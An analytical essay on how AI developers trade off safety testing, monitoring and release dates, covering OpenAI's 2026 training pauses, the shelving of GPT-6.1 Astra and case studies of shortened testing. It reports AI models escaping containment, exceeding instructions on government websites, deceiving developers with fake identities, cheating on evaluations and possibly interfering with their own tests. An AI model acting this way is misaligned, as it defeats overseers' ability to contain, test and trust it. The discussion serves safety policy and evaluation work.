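A company can apply this by scoring each measure on what it adds to those already in place. Hobbhahn wanted experiments on whether monitors that read a model's output and probes that read its internal activity miss the same cases, and a rough version takes little work. Suppose a monitor and a probe each miss 10 of the same 100 recorded incidents. If they miss them independently, they should have about one miss in common, so the probe would catch about nine of the ten incidents the monitor missed and be well worth adding. If they have nine misses in common, the probe would catch only one of the ten, and almost any other use of the time would be better.

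### The advantage of being easy to measure

A company knows the drawbacks of a safeguard much better than its benefits, because staff notice when it takes three weeks or delays a colleague but not when it prevents a theft. If two measures remove the same risk but only one produces a weekly count of alerts, the company will probably overrate that one. It may also try to raise the count by catching more minor violations, while the rare and serious ones get through.

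Commercial value distorts the choice in a similar way. Dung and Mai note that training on people's ratings became standard partly because it makes a model more useful and less likely to insult customers. Shah suggests that the ten employees combine monitoring with analyses the company wants, which is shrewd advice for people with no influence. But a company that accepts only safeguards with a side benefit will leave out those whose only benefit is preventing a disaster.

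Requiring that measures cause little disruption excludes even more of them. Limiting access to the weights, requiring a second person's approval and letting an assessor hold up a launch all work by restricting or delaying what people can do. Shlegeris's ten employees could not impose any of these measures, however much risk each removed. He was describing what people can do in a bad situation, and a company whose leaders have the authority to inconvenience their staff should not use his constraints to decide which measures are worth taking.

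The ranking also depends on which resources a company counts. The worked example counts only staff-weeks, but a company may also be short of chips. It may then have to drop monitoring for lack of computing power, even if monitoring is the best use of staff time. A company could avoid this by putting a price on each resource, as long as it can still buy more of each.

The calculation treats the budget as fixed, although it is the easiest number to measure. With two more weeks, the company in the example could keep security, tests, monitoring and staged release, and lower the remaining risk from 24.5 to 14.7 per cent. That is a larger reduction than it achieved by changing its plan after discovering that monitoring depends on tests.

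## The case for moving the date instead

With two more weeks, the company in the example could have kept both the tests and the monitoring, and most companies could give themselves that time. Developers usually choose their own release dates, often to suit a conference, a sale of shares or a rival's announcement. People who favor a delay see no reason to cut safeguards to meet a date that protects nobody.

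When a company postpones a launch, it usually loses mainly sales and prestige. Some deadlines, though, are set by events outside the company. For example, criminals may already have a model as strong as the one a company wants to give to defenders, in which case each week of delay leaves hospitals and banks more exposed. A company in that position has to decide which safety measures to cut.

People who hold this view also distrust any list of what to cut first. Once a company has agreed on such a list, a manager who is running late can treat the time set aside for the top item as spare. If that item is expert red-teaming, nobody has to show that this particular model doesn't need it, because the company has already accepted that it can go. Cuts also add up, since people tend to plan the next launch around how long the last one took. If each launch trims testing by a tenth and the next plan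 starts from the trimmed version, testing will take less than half its original time after seven launches.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, complained of deadline pressure when he quit. He wrote in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026 that the company's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

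However, a company without a list will still cut something when it is late, and whoever happens to be in the meeting may decide what. A private list for real emergencies would be better. The harm comes from using the list to plan ordinary launches, or from publishing it, because everyone then comes to regard the top items as optional.

### A minimum set

A company can set a minimum set of safeguards instead of a list of cuts. Months before a launch, it decides which safeguards must be in place before it trains, uses or releases the model, and it waits if one is missing. Hobbhahn's two conditions, secure weights and a first AI researcher that isn't scheming, are a very short minimum set. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains another. OpenAI invoked the framework in August 2026, when it promised to slow development of Astra until the right safeguards were ready, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release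 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

The conditions must be specific enough that a team can fail them. People who want to launch can easily persuade themselves that their monitoring is adequate, but if the monitor must catch 95 of 100 recorded incidents and catches only 80, they have to wait. The company should also decide beforehand who will judge whether the conditions are met, preferably someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch.

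Choosing the minimum set is a kind of ranking, since someone has to decide, for example, that monitoring belongs in it and an interpretability audit does not. But they decide before they know which launch will be late and which safeguard will be delaying it. However, whatever they leave out becomes easier to drop. If they include everything to avoid this, the company will be late so often that its managers start granting exceptions.

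### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI held back its own work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. Models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and on the night of 6 August the company concluded it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says a model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also does so if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

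Right after the break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code in its research clusters or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then checked each piece of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI did not date this pause, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, an Associated Press report (Condon, 2026), places the company's first halt in July. Engineers used the time to strengthen the research environments, attack them to find weaknesses and extend the monitoring to more of the company's work.

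OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August, while the company did smaller runs to see how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. By November it had a record-sized run for METR to examine, which may or may not be the one that was on hold. OpenAI admitted that the new security requirements had caused great cost and delays to its research, but it still released GPT-6 Astra in September.

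The pause had mixed results. On 20 September, a research model still reached the internet despite the work on containment. The wider monitoring may have helped OpenAI notice quickly, but better containment would have kept the model in. Security and monitoring also don't change a model's own tendencies. According to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In some of them it created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

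By 26 September OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes this pause to the research model's internet access. Condon adds that the pause began hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites during the summer. The company promised to resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and expected to have to pause again. Reuters reported on 24 October that training had resumed, so this pause lasted about four weeks.

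### Safety cases before training

On 28 September, during the second halt, OpenAI published early guidelines on what should be in place before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes them. The team responsible for a run writes a safety case that covers how it trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. Someone from another team then writes a dissent report, pointing out flaws in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run.

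Approval can also lapse. A run pauses automatically if staff do not acknowledge a high-priority alert within a set time. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run if someone finds a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security hole. These rules help under deadline pressure because the work stops by default, so nobody has to persuade a colleague who wants to continue.

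OpenAI was still introducing the rules internally. Safety cases may also be especially hard to write for training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that they normally concern whether a system is safe to deploy. But before a training run the model doesn't exist, so the team has to argue from earlier checkpoints and from the strength of its containment.

The forum post *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises another worry, that people who have to build an argument for safety may reason towards the answer they want. The dissent report is a sensible protection against this, but only if its author feels free to be harsh. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned that many of their former colleagues might not. The three had worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI, which had just fired them, and Wang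 had co-led its safety-case programme. They said they had acted within the company's norms, and feared that their dismissals had made others afraid to speak.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Also on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model's results in alignment tests were poor. Compared with earlier models, it was more deceptive and more likely to go beyond its instructions to finish a task. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that people expected the model to improve mainly at working without human help, which is when those two faults matter most.

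The announcement came at an awkward time, the day before DevDay, OpenAI's conference for software developers. But customers already had GPT-6 Astra, which was only a few weeks old. OpenAI said it would keep the base model behind GPT-6.1, build later versions of GPT-6 on it and work on the failings in the meantime. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* records that GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers may have waited only a few weeks longer for an improved Astra.

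A developer that releases a new model every month or so loses fairly little by skipping one, which weakens the excuse that a date cannot move. OpenAI's decision to wait also supports the case for testing, since the company would have had no particular reason to wait if it had dropped its alignment evaluations. It needed the results before the launch, and managers willing to act on them.

### What a month of waiting buys

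A pause of two or four weeks is short compared with the delays some people want before AI surpasses human experts. Two economic models by Li Gan of Texas A&M University, both published in November 2026, estimate what a much longer delay could achieve.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, imagines a developer whose AI has just become able to fully automate software engineering. At full speed, the developer needs another 18 months to build AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. It spends half of its computing power on capability research (making stronger models), 5 per cent on safety research and the rest on customers, and its total computing power doubles every six months. A regulator wants to guarantee that the monthly chance of catastrophe, meaning that humans irreversibly lose control of AI, stays below a ceiling of roughly 1 per cent. It also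 wants to guarantee that no milestone arrives more than 12 months late, because a rival might then take the lead.

In words, the equation for progress is

speed of progress = research ability of the current model × √(computing power used for capability research)

A developer that wants to double its speed with the same model therefore needs four times the computing power. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which protects all later models:

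growth of S per month = a × y(s)

Here s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research, y is a function that rises with that share, and a is the productivity of safety research. The danger at any moment is then

danger = danger without protection × e^(−S)

so it halves whenever S grows by about 0.69. If H is the total of the monthly dangers over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Gan sets this probability at 75 per cent for development at full speed, following a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

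Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times. If the developer used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at Gan's assumed productivity, and the whole task at least 17.2 months. The developer has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the permitted delay of 12. It can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes (17.2 divided by 30). The real minimum is slightly higher, because some of the computing power has to go to building the models.

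Gan proposes doing the safety research first and then following the original full-speed development path. This works because computing power keeps growing during the wait. A developer that starts a year late has four times as many chips, so it can follow the original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and much of the rest can go to more safety research. The safety research productivity that the plan requires is at most 21 per cent above the minimum that any possible rule would require. At that productivity, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of service, but they get nothing in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, the version of the plan with the smallest loss to customers starts with 7.5 months of safety research, and they lose 4.1 per cent of the five-year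 value.

All of this depends on how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. Suppose the developer stops everything else for 2.9 months to do safety research. At Gan's assumed productivity, the pause halves all later danger and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 50 per cent, ignoring the danger during the pause. If safety research is only a quarter as productive, the same pause lowers the chance from 75 to about 69 per cent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan considers this a reason for optimism, but points out that a regulator cannot put it into an equation.

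At Gan's assumed rate, two weeks of nothing but safety research would reduce later danger by about a tenth. That estimate is a poor guide to OpenAI's summer pause, because its engineers already knew which protections were missing and could estimate how long building them would take. A company can predict the benefit of waiting much more easily when it is finishing a monitor than when it is hoping for a discovery.

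Gan's other model, in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking extra computing power for safety from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from customers delays no milestone. If they give up 11.5 per cent of their services over the 18 months, the modelled chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent. Most of that loss comes early, when safety knowledge has the longest time to be useful. Letting the regulator slow capability research as well lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one further percentage point for the same loss of services.

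This weakens the case for moving the date, because it suggests that a company could remove a large part of the risk on schedule by serving its customers less. But Gan's answer changes if the chips used for research could not quickly serve customers once the research is finished, since customers then lose less from a delay. It also changes if research uses more than about 64 per cent of the computing power at the start. In one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 per cent of spending on computing went to uses other than serving paying customers. For a company like that, slowing capability research sacrifices less for safety than cutting service to customers.

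Both models use the AI Futures Project's judgements about the danger, so their percentages are no more reliable than those judgements. They also treat the rival as a fixed 12-month limit, when a real rival might speed up, slow down or copy the safety research.

### Rivals that do not wait

If a careful developer waits alone, a less careful one may take the lead and release something worse. Jackson reports that some users responded to the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson also thinks that Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, which are behind, have huge incentives to ignore safety concerns. OpenAI concedes that a company can lose ground by holding back alone.

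Whether the risk of losing the lead to a rival justifies launching on time depends on the length of the delay. Waiting reduces the overall danger if it removes more risk from the developer's own model than it adds by helping a rival. The added risk is the chance that the delay lets a rival take the lead, multiplied by the extra risk if that happens. Suppose a delay removes two percentage points of risk and has a 10 per cent chance of letting a rival take the lead. The rival's lead would have to add more than 20 percentage points of risk for launching on time to be safer. A two-week delay to finish a monitor will usually reduce the overall danger, but a year's delay to develop better alignment methods may not.

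Short waits can add up, however. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about six weeks in total between July and October. At that rate, pauses would take up four or five months of every year, and the AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of the next one. OpenAI's pauses didn't stop all of its research, so they set its progress back by less than six weeks. But a company that expects to pause repeatedly needs either a large lead or rivals that pause too.

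A delay helps only if the company uses the time to improve safety. Gan's models separate the danger of having a model in use, which grows every month, from the danger of building a stronger one, which depends on how much stronger it is. A pause adds months of the first danger and only postpones the second. If the company gives the freed chips to customers and learns nothing about safety, the total risk may rise. A delayed model can also be stolen before its release. OpenAI used its summer pause well, since it had a list of repairs and made them. A company that announces a delay should be able to name the work it will do and the result that would end the delay.

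### Who decides

Jackson credited OpenAI for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra but found it "incredibly worrying" that the decision was OpenAI's to make. A company profits from having the best model on the market, and its next managers may be less cautious. Jackson also questioned OpenAI's record, because it had repeatedly failed to contain its models and had apparently taken weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data. All the senior leaders who can veto a training run under OpenAI's guidelines also work for the company.

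This is an objection to the person who sets the date, and it doesn't weaken the case for moving the date. One of Jackson's readers answered that only OpenAI can decide not to release the model, because OpenAI built it. But the US government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, within hours and over a weakness that Anthropic considered minor, so governments evidently can stop a release. Jackson wants a regular procedure for assessing models before they come out.

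Some developers also want a binding rule, partly because it would apply to their rivals. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on a model's abilities, and promised to support state laws until Congress acts. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Korbak and colleagues also proposed that no company should adopt a design that makes its models harder to monitor as long as safety depends on monitoring.

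On 30 November OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis by ai-today.org, points out that the proposal leaves open where the limit lies and what a developer must do to pass. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, though he offered to collaborate.

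Any such agreement needs terms that outsiders can check. The AI Futures Project suggests several possibilities, including capping the risk of existential catastrophe that each company may impose at 1 per cent per month, and requiring companies to devote at least 70 per cent of their computing power to customers and 25 per cent to published safety research. A cap on risk would let the date move as far as safety requires, but assessors would have to estimate that risk. Shares of computing power are easier to observe, but a company might label capability research as safety research, and the risk would still depend on how productive the safety research was.

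Political support for any of this is uncertain. Condon reports that in September President Trump agreed with President Xi to share information on AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Until governments or companies agree on limits, keeping to a minimum set of safety measures is voluntary for each developer. Some companies' policies let them relax their requirements if a rival goes ahead without similar ones.

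## Does shorter testing miss dangers? The reported cases

How much a company loses by shortening its safety tests depends on what longer tests would have found. OpenAI has come closest to comparing the two, because it tested GPT-4 for about six months and some later models for only days. But it has not published a longer test of those later models, so most of the evidence about what short tests miss is indirect.

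### From six months to a few days

Testers had up to six months with GPT-4 before its launch in March 2023. Someone familiar with the testing told the Financial Times that testers found dangerous abilities only after two months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

This is the most direct evidence that long tests find things that short ones miss, but it is one remark by an unnamed person, and it doesn't identify the abilities or explain the delay. The testers may have needed two months to learn how to get the most out of an unfamiliar model. Or they may have spent the first weeks inventing tests that OpenAI could reuse, which would let the next team make the same discovery much sooner.

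OpenAI's safety team reportedly had about a week to test GPT-4o before its release in May 2024. The company had sent out invitations to the launch party before the team ran its tests, and one source told reporters that "we basically failed at the process". OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. No harm has been publicly traced to that week of testing. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users came almost a year later and went through its own tests.

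The best-known case is o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released on 16 April 2025. A few days earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers "just days" to evaluate its newest models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the newspaper's information to eight people. Testers would normally have expected several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), and some had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. One person who was testing o3 called the change "a recipe for disaster". All these articles retell the same Financial Times story, so the claim rests on the same eight people each time.

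Some of the complaints were about particular tests. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune models for some of its danger testing, which means training a copy further on specialist data, such as virology, to see how much a determined expert could get out of it. This takes custom data and outside experts as well as computing power. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI had done it only with older, weaker models. For example, its safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuned result for GPT-4o but none for any newer model. The testing therefore left out the models most likely to be dangerous.

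A former technical employee also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints and then released a model that it had trained further.

OpenAI replied that it needed less time because it had automated some of its tests. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, that no agreed standard requires fine-tuning, and that it documents its methods openly.

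Automation is a reasonable defence of a shorter timetable, but it doesn't address the complaint that OpenAI had not run some tests. The reply about checkpoints could be right, but Anthropic's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 is a reason to check. Anthropic tested several checkpoints and found that some did better on weapons tests and others on hacking or working alone, so it used the highest score any of them achieved. Those checkpoints came from many points in training, and OpenAI's may have been much closer to the finished model. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing scores for both its checkpoints and the finished model.

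According to the o3 system card, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model was below the High threshold in all three kinds of ability that the company tracks. No later finding is known to have overturned that judgement.

In the same week, OpenAI dropped one kind of test entirely. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company would no longer assess models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, for instance to swing an election. Even a two-day test might catch a model far more persuasive than its predecessors. Without one, OpenAI would have to notice the problem after release, while people were using the model.

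### Reports that came late or never

Sometimes outsiders know only that a company released a model without the usual report. The company may have cut the tests short, or it may have tested carefully and been slow to write up the results. Without the report, outsiders can't tell which happened, and they can't point out gaps in the tests while there is still time to fill them.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, which is Google's name for a system card. A week later, a spokesperson said Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Google promised a detailed technical report only once the whole 2.5 series was generally available, and a separate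 report on dangerous abilities "soon". One governance expert called the six-page card "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025). Google published the longer report in late June.

Part of the dispute was over what counts as a release. The public could use the model from March, but Google called it a preview and, in a later edition of the card, renamed that version "Experimental". In August, 60 British lawmakers asked Google to count a release from the day the public gets access (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*).

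The lawmakers also wanted to know who had tested the model. PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*, a timeline by the campaign group that organized the letter, notes that Google added a mention of outside testers on 28 April but did not name them. Google replied to the lawmakers that its models, including Gemini 2.5, undergo rigorous checks, some of them by the UK's AI Security Institute. But Google has also said it gave the institute the model only after the March release. The institute could still find problems then, but too late to prevent users from being exposed to them. There are no reports of harm from the delay.

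OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it released on 14 April 2025. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to AllSides (2025). OpenAI argued that reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini outperformed it on many benchmarks, but those two came out two days after GPT-4.1. *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* compared the new model with those OpenAI had already released. GPT-4.1 was the best of them at repairing real software, solving 54.6 per cent of tasks against 49.3 per cent for the runner-up, o3-mini. The announcement's appendix has headings for academic knowledge, coding, following instructions, long documents, images and the use of tools, but not for safety.

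Some safety scores appeared later, when OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports that the model scored 0.96 for resisting jailbreaks written by people, but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test. The StrongReject score was worse than those of o3 and the small GPT-4o mini. OpenAI may have known about this weakness from the start, but software companies that built products on GPT-4.1 in the meantime could not have learned about it from a system card.

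Elon Musk's company xAI had the longest delay. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 with no safety report and did not answer questions about whether it would publish one. According to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested for dangerous abilities, but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at its rival Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless" and asked whether the results would have shown a need for more safeguards.

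xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated six weeks after the model's release on 9 July, reports that the model scored 60 or 71 per cent, depending on the version, on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. Human experts score 22 per cent. xAI called biology its area of highest concern and put filters against biological and chemical weapons on all its products, but did not state when it switched them on. If the filters were running at release, only the documentation was late, but if xAI added them in August, people had six weeks with a model that outscored experts and had weaker protection. The card doesn't show which happened, because xAI reported results for the versions "now available" to customers, which may differ from those it launched.

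Grok 4 also showed other faults soon after launch. When people asked for its opinion on political subjects, it sometimes searched for what Musk thought. When they asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found a meme in which an earlier Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". xAI changed the model's instructions to stop both behaviors. Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to its customers, tested it separately and found it less aligned than the other models it evaluated for the same service, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4* page.

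This is the clearest case of a release with visible faults, but it is weak evidence about the length of testing. A tester could have asked the model for its surname in the first minute, so probably nobody thought to ask. xAI did improve its reporting. The August card was its first, according to AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, and its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) was ready by 17 November, while that model was still new.

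### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own tests

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that staff had used the model extensively to repair the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". It warned that a misaligned model could interfere with the tests through this work, and that hurried teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

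Anthropic thought the risk was small in this case because it considered models trained by its current methods unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, because some of the evidence comes from tests that the model helped to repair. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique of the card, makes this objection, though it also calls Anthropic more transparent than any other leading developer. Anthropic could avoid the circularity fairly easily by having a person, or an older model it already trusts, review every change to the testing software, but this is the kind of work that gets dropped when a launch is close.

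Much of the slow testing still went ahead. Anthropic ran a trial with experts to measure how much the model helped with biological work, brought in outside red-teamers, and had a separate internal team criticise the findings. A report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' or developers' work was not finished in time, so Anthropic published it a few days after the launch. In its review, METR pointed to the minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed.

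Answering some questions about Opus 4.6 required harder tests, and an extra month with the existing ones would not have helped. The model solved nearly all the problems in one of Anthropic's hacking benchmarks, and Anthropic concluded that its current tests could no longer track progress in hacking. The model's scores had also roughly reached the level at which Anthropic could no longer easily rule out that it could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic therefore relied on a survey of 16 employees. None believed that the model could do the whole job, though some thought it might with sufficiently good software around it.

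### What outside testers could do in the time

METR said it had tested o3 and o4-mini in "a relatively short time" before their release, using only simple scaffolds, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it work in many steps. METR expected that both models could have scored higher with more testing effort. It added that testing abilities before release is not enough alone to manage the risk.

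The short test was still worth doing, because it caught o3 cheating to raise its scores. By June 2025, METR was reporting increasingly clear examples of such cheating in recent models. In a few days, METR could notice a common fault but could not find the limit of what the models could do.

METR had the same problem with o1 in 2024. It had about ten days for testing, which was too short to resolve failures that looked like faults in the test setup. Such faults make a model look safer than it is, and METR could not confidently say how capable o1 might be once they were fixed.

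The error can be large. On one automated test, Opus 4.6 achieved more than twice the performance with an experimental scaffold that it did with Anthropic's standard one. An outside tester with three days and only the standard scaffold would have reported less than half of what the model could do.

Apollo Research had a different problem with Opus 4.6. The model recognised that it was being tested, so Apollo could not produce meaningful results. With more time, Apollo might have built scenarios that the model took for real work.

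Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator rather than a tester, made the general complaint in *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*. He had often criticized OpenAI for short evaluations, and he wrote that Anthropic too was now releasing a model every month or two and giving outsiders only days to test it. "This is not enough time", he wrote. He still expected that he would have been content to release Opus 4.6 after proper testing. If so, the hurry left Anthropic less certain but did not lead it to a wrong decision.

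Shayne Longpre, an AI researcher at MIT, agreed that testers need more time but thought letting more people test was even more important. A company's own team can't cover all the languages and professions in which people use a model. He suggested rewards for reporting faults and legal protection for those who look for them. A company could arrange both well before a launch.

### What companies cut and what they kept

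| Release | What was short, late or absent | What went ahead | What came to light later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Nothing reported | About six months of testing | Dangerous abilities found two months in, before launch |
| GPT-4o (2024) | Safety team's time, reportedly cut to about a week | Internal tests | No known harm |
| o3 (2025) | Testers' time; fine-tuned biology tests | Automated tests, internal review, a brief outside test | No known harm |
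| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Report by three weeks; UK government testing until after release | Internal tests, according to Google | No known harm |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | System card | Performance benchmarks | A weak score on one jailbreak test |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Report by six weeks | Tests for dangerous abilities, according to an adviser | Odd behaviour that users noticed; expert-level biology scores |
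| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | Outside testers' time; careful repair of tests; sabotage report by a few days | Expert trial, red-teaming, tests of several checkpoints | Minor misbehaviour that the alignment assessment missed |

Companies most often cut expert studies, outside testing and the published report, and they nearly always kept automated tests and internal reviews. This is what we would expect if companies were simply short of time, since work that needs outside experts takes longest to arrange.

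The pattern also fits the companies' commercial interests. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), whose author works at a company that insures AI risks, argues that markets push firms to prevent small accidents with their products but give them too little reason to prevent catastrophes that fall mainly on other people. A customer will switch to another model if one writes poor code, but loses nothing if the developer skips a study of biological weapons, and may prefer the earlier release. GPT-4.1, for example, launched with dozens of performance scores but no system card.

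### The second half of 2026

From July 2026 the reported pattern changed, at least at OpenAI. The company paused training several times and in September shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in alignment tests. In 2025 people had complained that OpenAI's testers had too few days to find such a reason to wait. In the autumn of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic gave outside assessors longer access.

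The pressure continued. In October 2026, after the shelving, David Robinson complained about OpenAI's sprint from launch to launch. In June, METR had again relied on a quick test of Claude Mythos 5 that failed to find the model's limits.

Critics also began to worry more about whether the tests work at all. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that more intelligent models are better at deceiving tests and may seem aligned while having serious hidden problems (quoted in Klain, *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, 2026). He thought developers could make a lot of progress in one or two years by building a much broader set of evaluations and checking them against interpretability. Klain, who writes about software testing, objected that this way of talking about models lets companies avoid responsibility for releasing them. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation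 catch up?* (2026) also presents the limits of today's testing as a problem for how the United States governs new risks.

Amodei's one or two years are for inventing new tests, and delaying a single launch by a month doesn't provide that time. If he is right, keeping a team working on new tests all year is more useful than adding a week of testing before each launch, and that team must be protected from being reassigned whenever a launch is late.

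*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposes a fixed minimum period for safety testing. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies a checkpoint's exact weights, and could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing for a set number of days. The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90, because more capable models have problems that take longer to surface, such as those that arise when many copies work together or when a model keeps memories over a long task. Training could continue during the wait, so that developers would not be tempted to submit fewer checkpoints.

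A fixed wait removes the incentive to rush the tests, because finishing early doesn't shorten the wait, but it doesn't ensure that the time is used well. METR had about ten days with o1 and could not set an upper bound on the model's abilities, so ten days looks short as a starting figure for the hardest questions, though it may be about right for catching common faults.

### How far to trust the record

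Calendar time is a poor measure of how much testing happened. To find in one week what GPT-4's testers found after two months, a team would have to work almost nine times as fast. Automated benchmarks can speed up that much, but experts exploring an unfamiliar model can't. OpenAI's defence is therefore more convincing for the tests it kept than for those it cut.

The anonymous sources are harder to judge. Testers have good reason to stay anonymous, because their jobs or future access may depend on the company. But people with a grievance are more likely to contact a journalist, and each of the eight may have seen only part of OpenAI's testing. METR's statements about o3 and Anthropic's about Opus 4.6 deserve more weight. METR spoke in its own name about a company it hoped to keep working with, and Anthropic admitted something that made its tests look worse.

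The lack of known disasters is only weak evidence that shorter testing is safe. Even if all six releases from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6 count as rushed, six is a small sample. The exact form of the 3/n rule for small numbers gives an upper limit of 39 per cent, so we can't rule out that more than a third of such releases would end badly. The models may also have been too weak to do great harm however badly the companies tested them, in which case we can learn little from them about the stronger models of late 2026. And a developer may never have heard about some harm, such as a model's help with a weapon that has not yet been used.

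The cases make it likely that short tests miss information, especially about the most a model can do. They don't show that a company has released a catastrophic model because its tests were short. But not knowing a model's upper limit mattered less when models were well below expert level at hacking and laboratory work. OpenAI could be fairly relaxed about underestimating o3 by a third, but not about underestimating Astra by that much.

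### What would settle the question

A developer could partly answer this question from records it probably already has. If it published when testers made each serious finding, outsiders could see how many came in the first week and how many in the third month. The remark about GPT-4 covers only one such finding. If nearly all the serious findings from many models came early, a company would have better grounds for shortening its tests.

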